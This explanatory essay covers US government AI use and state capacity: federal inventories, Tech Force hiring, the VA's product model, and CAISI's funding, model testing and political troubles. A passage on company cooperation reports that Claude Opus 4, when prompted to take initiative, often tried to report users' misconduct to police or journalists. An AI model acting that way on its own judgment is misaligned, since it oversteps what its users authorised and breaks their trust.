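Forty-one agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, up 69 percent in a year and five times the 2023 total. Five large agencies accounted for more than half of them. The 13 large agencies listed an average of 211 uses each, while the 11 small ones listed about five each, together 2 percent of the total. Some of this gap reflects what the agencies do, but small agencies also have less money and fewer people to spare for experiments.

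These counts are a poor measure of how much AI the government uses. Agencies decide what to list, and some entered ordinary statistical programming languages as separate uses. The Defense Department and some intelligence agencies don't have to report, and the lists leave out DOGE's own projects. OMB clarified its instructions in 2024 and 2025, which probably accounts for some of the growth. Where agencies gave a stage of development, nearly 60 percent of the uses were still pilots or at an earlier stage.

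The technologists who had expanded a pilot stressed that a supervisor had explicitly allowed them to experiment. Others worked under senior officials who had no spare money or didn't understand the technology well enough to back it. Budgeting makes this worse, because agencies start planning about a year and a half before the fiscal year begins and have to guess what AI will be able to do by then. Brookings also found too few AI specialists. Just under 3 percent of the 56,000 technical jobs the government had advertised since 2016 mentioned AI.

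Several of the rules Brookings picks out are much older than the safeguards Pahlka criticised in 2024. They include procurement rules, security approvals designed for software that rarely changes, and the Paperwork Reduction Act, which can add six to nine months before an agency may survey its users. This supports her general argument that procedure slows agencies down, but does little to support her prediction that consultation and equity studies would be the requirements that stopped AI. OMB had softened or dropped some of those requirements by then.

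Brookings also found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact systems already in use lacked some of the risk management information that OMB requires. As with the earlier federal requirements, agencies had used AI without complying in full. The public cannot tell whether an agency skipped the tests or did them and failed to report them.

### Why faster steps may not make a faster service

In the January Niskanen paper *AI in government*, Ann Lewis (2026) explains why a growing list of AI uses might bring little improvement. She is a former director at the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing and shared technology.

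Her first concern is that the government, which outsources most of its technology work, tends to let vendors decide what the technology should fix. Vendors naturally describe problems that their own products solve. Some sell a move from a very old system to a slightly newer one as "AI-ready". Agencies often can't keep what they save, and spending deadlines push them to use their whole budget, so cheaper technology seldom means a smaller bill. Pahlka similarly told ChinaTalk that AI has sharply cut the cost of writing software but existing contracts don't reflect this, and she expects it to take decades before the government pays less.

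Brookings found that agencies had developed in-house about half of the AI uses that were not yet deployed, while contractors had worked on 72 percent of those in full operation. Newer projects may be relying more on government staff, which Ann Lewis and Pahlka would welcome. Or agencies may be able to build a prototype but need a vendor to turn it into a working service. The data are not enough to tell these explanations apart, and most of the uses listed in 2025 came with no details of how they were developed.

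Ann Lewis also argues that improving one task often does not improve the whole service. Her example is the Office of Personnel Management, which processes federal employees' retirements. It could use AI to extract data from scanned files, but staff would still have to fetch paper records from underground storage in Boyers, Pennsylvania.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a retirement case takes 100 days, 10 of which are spent extracting data. AI that extracts the data ten times faster cuts those 10 days to one and the whole case to 91 days, a fall of 9 percent. Even instant extraction would leave the case at 90 days. In general, if a step takes a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the total time falls by a fraction *p*(1 − 1/*s*).

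The result depends heavily on *p*. If extraction took 60 of the 100 days, the same tool would save 54. The agency would also have to count waiting time. If files sit for weeks because too few people can extract the data, a faster tool could clear the queue and save those weeks, but it would save almost nothing if the files are waiting for someone to fetch the paper. Ann Lewis gives no timings for the real process, so her example explains how a gain could disappear but doesn't establish that this one would.

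She recommends starting with pilots in low-risk work, such as cleaning data, searching documents and tracking cases. A product team would define the problem before choosing a tool, set limits on what the AI may do, and keep people responsible for legal and ethical judgments. Pahlka and Greenway are warier of pilots, because an agency usually stops learning when a pilot ends and the national launch begins. They would keep the same team testing and changing the service after launch. Since so many federal AI uses are still at an early stage, what agencies do after their pilots will matter more than how many pilots they run.

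### Could advanced AI make reform unnecessary?

*The Agentic State*, a white paper by Luukas Ilves that Pahlka endorsed, describes services that act before anyone applies, workflows that organise themselves, and procurement systems that negotiate within limits set by officials. It also describes six "enablement" layers that have to support all this, so Ilves does not expect the technology to do the job alone. Others go further and expect AI to improve so much that governments could give it all their data, tell it what outcomes they want, and let it work out the rest. Reforming hiring and procurement would then be a waste of effort.

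Ann Lewis calls it a worthwhile long-term aspiration but doubts that governments can rely on autonomous systems soon. She rejects the idea that AI could replace institutional reform, partly because she thought in January 2026 that AI of that kind was very far off and that its effects would be incremental. The technology has since advanced much faster than she expected. By December 2026, AI agents often complete software jobs that would take a skilled engineer a day or more, and developers run large teams of these agents. An AI system that could rewrite most of an agency's software no longer looks distant.

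Her other argument, which does not depend on how capable the models are, is that an agent can do only what someone has authorised it to do. To settle a pension, it needs access to records in several offices, legal authority to make the decision, and approval from whoever will answer for a mistake. A better model could do some of the groundwork, such as connecting old databases or drafting a data-sharing agreement, but it still couldn't grant itself permission. In the retirement illustration, the other steps still take 90 days after AI has made extraction instant.

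A government could respond by waiving the approvals. Pennsylvania's governor did something similar in 2023, when he used emergency powers to reopen a collapsed stretch of Interstate 95 in under two weeks. But deciding which approvals an AI system may skip, and who is liable when it makes a mistake, is itself institutional reform. Capable AI may make that reform more urgent.

Pahlka uses New Jersey's 7,119 pages of unemployment insurance rules as her example of what AI can and can't fix. Her ChinaTalk interviewer estimated that people would need tens of thousands of hours to map and simplify them, and AI could do most of that work. In Ohio, a team in the lieutenant governor's office used AI to find 2 million words that the state could easily cut from its code. But Pahlka points out that AI can rewrite a law but can't get it passed. Nobody has proposed how long New Jersey's rules should be,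 though she thinks the answer is more than 20 pages and far fewer than 7,000.

Pahlka's interviewer guessed that governments could fix about 80 percent of such problems before reaching real political disagreement. She liked the number but would not vouch for it. She used to believe that reformers could get rid of a bad rule by showing how foolish it was, but has since learned that every such rule has people who benefit from it. Legislators also write detailed rules because they can't agree on the goal. One may want a health programme to keep people out of emergency rooms while another wants it to cut costs, and both can vote for the same procedures. An AI system told to simplify those procedures would have to choose between the goals or refer the choice back to the legislators.

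New Jersey also complicates Pahlka's case. She and Greenway praise its unemployment insurance team for improving the online service every few days during and after the pandemic. The state did this without first removing its rules, so a good product team can evidently improve a service under thousands of pages of regulation. The rules may still prevent the state from handling a surge in claims, which is Pahlka's main worry.

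### The Department of Veterans Affairs

In September 2026, Niskanen published *Built for the veteran*, a study of the Department of Veterans Affairs' (VA) long-standing use of the product operating model, along with a playbook for other agencies. Solitaire Carroll, Sara Thomas, Holly Sydnor and Victoria Hernandez-Corretjer wrote both. They argue that the VA applied the model to the whole organisation, not just individual websites, and won veterans' trust by serving them consistently. According to *Proof that it can be done*, Niskanen's preview of the study, the improvements lasted through several administrations and changes of leadership.

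Other accounts support parts of this. Pahlka and Greenway report that VA's best teams insist on having enough government engineers to make urgent changes themselves, while most agencies have to negotiate a contract amendment. Harvard's Belfer Center reports that staff feared the Trump administration would dismantle VA's digital team in 2017. The team survived, and in November 2018 it launched a new VA.gov that brought the department's online services together.

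VA is a better test of the model than a short pilot because its reforms had to outlast the people who began them. But it is only one agency, and Niskanen chose it because it had done well. Veterans' trust could also rise for reasons unrelated to the digital team, such as better medical care or more generous benefits. To separate these effects, researchers would need to compare VA with similar agencies that kept the project model, or compare VA services that changed at different times. Good digital services can also exist alongside serious failures elsewhere in the same department. Pahlka and Greenway's report opens with a list of headlines about government failure, including one about VA's mental health care.

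The Belfer Center attributes the digital team's survival to White House support as well as good work inside VA. Another agency could follow the playbook closely and still lose its service under a new president, as the IRS did with Direct File.

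## In-house expertise and the regulation of AI companies, 2023 to 2026

The digital teams at Veterans Affairs and the IRS depended on in-house technical expertise, meaning government employees (not contractors) who can build, buy, test or judge technology. As Ann Lewis warned, an agency without this expertise tends to let vendors define its needs. A regulator without it is worse off, because it has to rely on an AI company for evidence about whether that company's product is dangerous.

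### Two hiring drives

Biden's AI order of October 2023 began an "AI talent surge" that brought about 250 people into government in its first year, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*. Pahlka's account of federal hiring suggests one reason the number was so small. A mandate to hire doesn't help human resources officers understand a programmer's résumé, which was the problem Jack Cable faced when he applied for a government job.

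But agencies could already bypass that officer. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had let them skip most of the usual hiring procedures for technical AI jobs, as Mahmood (2026) points out in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. Mahmood thinks attracting candidates is harder than selecting them. Better hiring rules alone would not have closed the pay gap with industry. The main federal pay scale was capped at $195,200 in 2025, while the median software engineer at an AI company earned more than $500,000. Recruits from industry may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies.

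In December 2025, OPM launched a larger drive, the US Tech Force, to recruit 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, for terms of up to two years. OPM finds and assesses the candidates, and agencies hire and pay them. About 30 companies, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Palantir, agreed to offer training or nominate employees, and OPM planned to draw most of the managers from these companies.

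More than 35,000 people expressed interest in Tech Force in the first month. By May 2026, OPM had hired about 200, but only 10 had started work. About 60 were at work in June and about 500 by November 17, half the goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Kupor, who runs OPM, said the programme was "going really well". The Energy Department's chief information officer complained that onboarding took too long. Another official, Pete Waterman, wrote on LinkedIn that the legal preference for veterans had made hiring difficult, and spent some time on administrative leave because of the post.

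The Tech Force has brought in about twice as many people as the talent surge did over a similar period. It will do less for the regulation of AI companies than its size suggests, because its listed projects include installing AI tools, modernising data and building digital services, and LawAI noted that testing advanced models was not among them. The short terms also fit badly with the product operating model, which relies on lasting teams. A House bill would give technology fellows a faster route to permanent jobs (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*).

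### What a regulator would need

Pahlka and Ann Lewis write about government's own use of technology, while an earlier Niskanen author, Ryan Hagemann, wrote about regulating new technologies. He published *Soft Law for Hard Problems* with Jennifer Huddleston Skees and Adam Thierer in 2018, before Niskanen's Project on State Capacity began. "Soft law" means guidance, voluntary standards and other informal tools that agencies use when formal rules would take too long.

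Organisations other than Niskanen have done most of the work of extending the state capacity argument to AI companies. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Egan, Michaels and Withers want government to be able to understand new AI capabilities, change policy quickly and respond to incidents. The Institute for Progress (IFP) uses Niskanen's term, writing that "readiness requires state capacity".

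A regulator first has to know what a new model can do, preferably before its public release. This requires both staff and access to the model, and in November 2025 companies provided access voluntarily. Egan and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic routinely gave government testers early access to their flagship models, but it was unclear how much Google and xAI shared. They also give reasons companies might share less over time. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Opus 4 model, when prompted to take initiative, would often try to report users' serious misconduct to the police or journalists. The company drew criticism for this, although other companies' models sometimes did the same. Another developer's lawyers reportedly advised against working with government on tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks because of possible liability.

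The regulator also has to check companies' claims about their models, which takes more than running a standard test. According to IFP, evaluators must experiment with the software around a model to find its best performance. They then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was faulty. A company that wants a reassuring result has little reason to test this thoroughly, and a regulator without specialists could not tell that the testing was incomplete.

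Writing rules that stay workable is harder still. Egan and colleagues estimate that a typical federal rulemaking takes two to three years. Over just 180 days in 2025, the length of software task that AI models could complete nearly tripled. A two-year rulemaking spans about four such periods, so at that pace models would be completing tasks some 60 to 80 times longer by its end. The pace may not hold, but a rule that names a fixed capability could easily be out of date when it takes effect. Pahlka's complaint about waterfall development applies to such rules too. The CNAS paper proposes playbooks, prepared in advance and kept up to date, that list which legal powers officials could use against each risk.

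Government also needs staff who can respond when an AI system causes harm. The CNAS paper calls for AI companies to help rewrite the response plans of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and to rehearse with government. But CISA has lost around 1,000 workers, according to *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* (Starks, 2026). The Brennan Center puts the reduction at a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and notes that Trump's June 2026 order on AI security relies on the agency. Mary Ellen Callahan, a former homeland security official, argued in Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) that any collective action on AI should include rebuilding government's expertise, starting now.

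Even a fully staffed agency cannot test an AI model without access to it. In spring 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. IFP reports that CISA still had no access weeks later.

### CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) comes closest of any federal office to doing this work. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2026, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence*, and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

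NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) isn't a regulator. According to NIST, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and runs unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also represents the industry it tests, because it is supposed to defend American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

CAISI's access to models has widened. It had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from 2024, and later added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, credits it with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but Mahmood counted only 20 to 30 full-time employees in March. Those staff are also easy to lose. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety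 Institute* recounts that in early 2025 nearly all of them were on probation, and a memo that seemed to tell agencies to dismiss probationary staff could have ended the institute. The administration then clarified the memo.

Nearly everyone who has studied CAISI wants it to have more money, though they disagree about how much:

| Budget | Millions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| CAISI in fiscal 2026, including a loan | About 15 |
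| House bill of June 2026 | 20 |
| IFP's estimate for a limited version | 26 |
| White House request for fiscal 2027 | 27 |
| Egan and colleagues | 59.2 |
| Mahmood | 50 to 100 |
| IFP's estimate for all its assigned tasks | 84 |
| Britain's AI Security Institute, fiscal 2026 | 88 |

IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing, and testing large models takes a lot of it.

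Money would not give CAISI authority. Transformer reports that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to it. In 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models offline. CAISI seems to have tested one of them only days before, and its director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But the decision came out of a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The tests seem to have had little effect on it, even though CAISI had staff and access and belongs to the department that formally made the decision.

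CAISI has little protection from the White House either. In April 2026, the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where he had worked. His successor resigned within months. In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. A letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) raised reports of this with two White House officials. By November, CAISI had only an acting director, and the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Some people told the reporter that the move could bring CAISI more prominence and money, and others feared political interference with its findings.

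Some work continues. In October, Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks it had developed in partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). But the public can no longer see how CAISI judges the main American models.

CNAS and the America First Policy Institute both want CAISI to have more money and a stronger role in coordinating other agencies. Mahmood adds that CAISI has too many tasks and no statute to protect it from the next administration. He wants Congress to define its mission, including a quarterly report to national security leaders on competition with other countries. Egan and colleagues go further on regulating companies. They want officials to plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case voluntary cooperation fails, and they want Congress to protect employees who report dangers.

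A House committee advanced a bill in June to establish CAISI in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026), which would make it harder to abolish. The bill would not oblige anyone to act on CAISI's findings, but Britain's institute also has no regulatory powers and seems to have more influence. The British institute works closely with the national cybersecurity agency, and its technology chief also advises the prime minister. Transformer found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's own accounts of their 2026 models credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none.

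### California's inventory

States have passed AI laws with even fewer specialists to carry them out. *“Going Back to Cali” for AI Governance Lessons* (Siegel Singh, 2026), written for the Federation of American Scientists, examines a 2023 California law that required the state's technology department to list every high-risk automated decision system in state agencies. The department polled officials in two rounds of email and reported that there were none. Yet the Employment Development Department, whose backlog Pahlka had investigated in 2020, was using a commercial algorithm to score unemployment claims for likely fraud, and the state's health insurance exchange was using software to help judge eligibility.

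Siegel Singh blames a shortage of technical staff and a haphazard process. Some of her other examples, such as a chatbot for students seeking financial aid, may not count as high-risk under the law, but it is harder to argue that the fraud scores don't. Agencies also have an obvious motive to answer "none", since any other answer invites questions, and hiring engineers would not remove that motive. The law covered only the state's own tools. A state that tried to regulate AI companies would face businesses with better lawyers and more to hide than its own agencies have.

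### Does a regulator need less procedure?

Niskanen's complaints about procedure mostly concern agencies that provide something, such as benefits or tax filing, or that permit someone to build. Delays at these agencies hurt the people who are waiting. A regulator uses government's power against a company, and some of the procedures that slow it down exist to protect the company. If officials can take a product off the market, its maker should be able to see the evidence, answer it and go to court.

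A few powerful people imposed the export controls on Mythos and Fable quickly and with little formal process, which looks nothing like vetocracy. The White House had already removed Burns partly over his link to Anthropic, so an outsider has some reason to wonder whether the controls were based only on the models' capabilities. A published assessment and a written explanation would have helped settle that question. AEI's *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* warns that every improvised decision sets a precedent, which can make the next one more arbitrary.

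Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* favours independent oversight spread across several bodies, because laws that depend on a cooperative president fail easily. Biden's AI order lasted less than a week into Trump's term. Lindsey could object that every extra overseer is someone else who can block a decision. Bagley's point about complicated procedures also applies, since the biggest AI companies can afford to master them. Both objections are fair, but they apply to some procedures much more than others. Having résumés screened by people who can't understand them does nothing to protect companies from abuse, while a duty to give reasons does protect them and need not take years.

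Nick Caputo, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins, argued in an essay that AI could improve how agencies gather information, reason and decide, and make their reasoning easier to inspect. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, the economist Broughel (2026) replies that agencies mostly settle decisions outside the formal process, and that unless their incentives change, officials would use AI to write better-looking justifications for what they had already decided.

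He also expects AI to degrade the information agencies receive. A detailed public comment on a proposed rule used to take a lot of work, which showed that its author had something at stake. Once anyone can produce one with little effort, agencies may start to discount them all, and people with relevant knowledge will stop writing them. Even before generative AI, nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 internet rule were fabricated.

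Caputo accepts that incentives matter and that legal reform is probably necessary. But he thinks Congress, the courts and the public could use advanced AI to check agencies' decisions directly, which would give officials a reason to decide well. He and Broughel are discussing AI tools, but Broughel's argument applies equally to expert staff. With twice as many testers, CAISI might have produced a better assessment of Mythos, and the decision might still have been the same. Caputo's answer depends on outsiders being able to see the evidence, and they now cannot see CAISI's main assessments.

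### Build capacity first, simplify the rules, or regulate less?

*Radical Optionality* recommends building capacity first, through steps that do little to hinder innovation. Governments would require companies to report on their most advanced systems, protect whistleblowers and set up secure ways to share what they learn. This makes sense because officials need the information whatever they later decide. But it is politically difficult, because Congress tends to fund offices that have a job to do, and CAISI has no legal duties that would force Congress to act.

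Simpler rules would demand less of a small staff. It is easier to check whether a company has published its test results than to judge whether its model is safe enough. California's law required little more than a list. A draft House bill would require leading developers to hire a licensed outside auditor, but not to follow the auditor's advice. The government would still need someone who could tell which auditors were good.

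Weak capacity can also be a reason to regulate less, since a regulator that doesn't understand a technology may do more harm than good. But a government needs expertise to judge when to leave an industry alone. Mahmood, who favours deregulation, wants more federal AI experts partly so that they can find rules to remove before those rules hold companies back. The federal government still intervened in the industry in 2026, and Anthropic was affected, even though there was no settled regulatory regime.

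Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that nothing may happen until a frightening incident makes Congress suddenly eager to expand CAISI. That would be a bad time to start hiring, because experienced staff would have to stop their own work to train new recruits, as they did at California's unemployment department in 2020.
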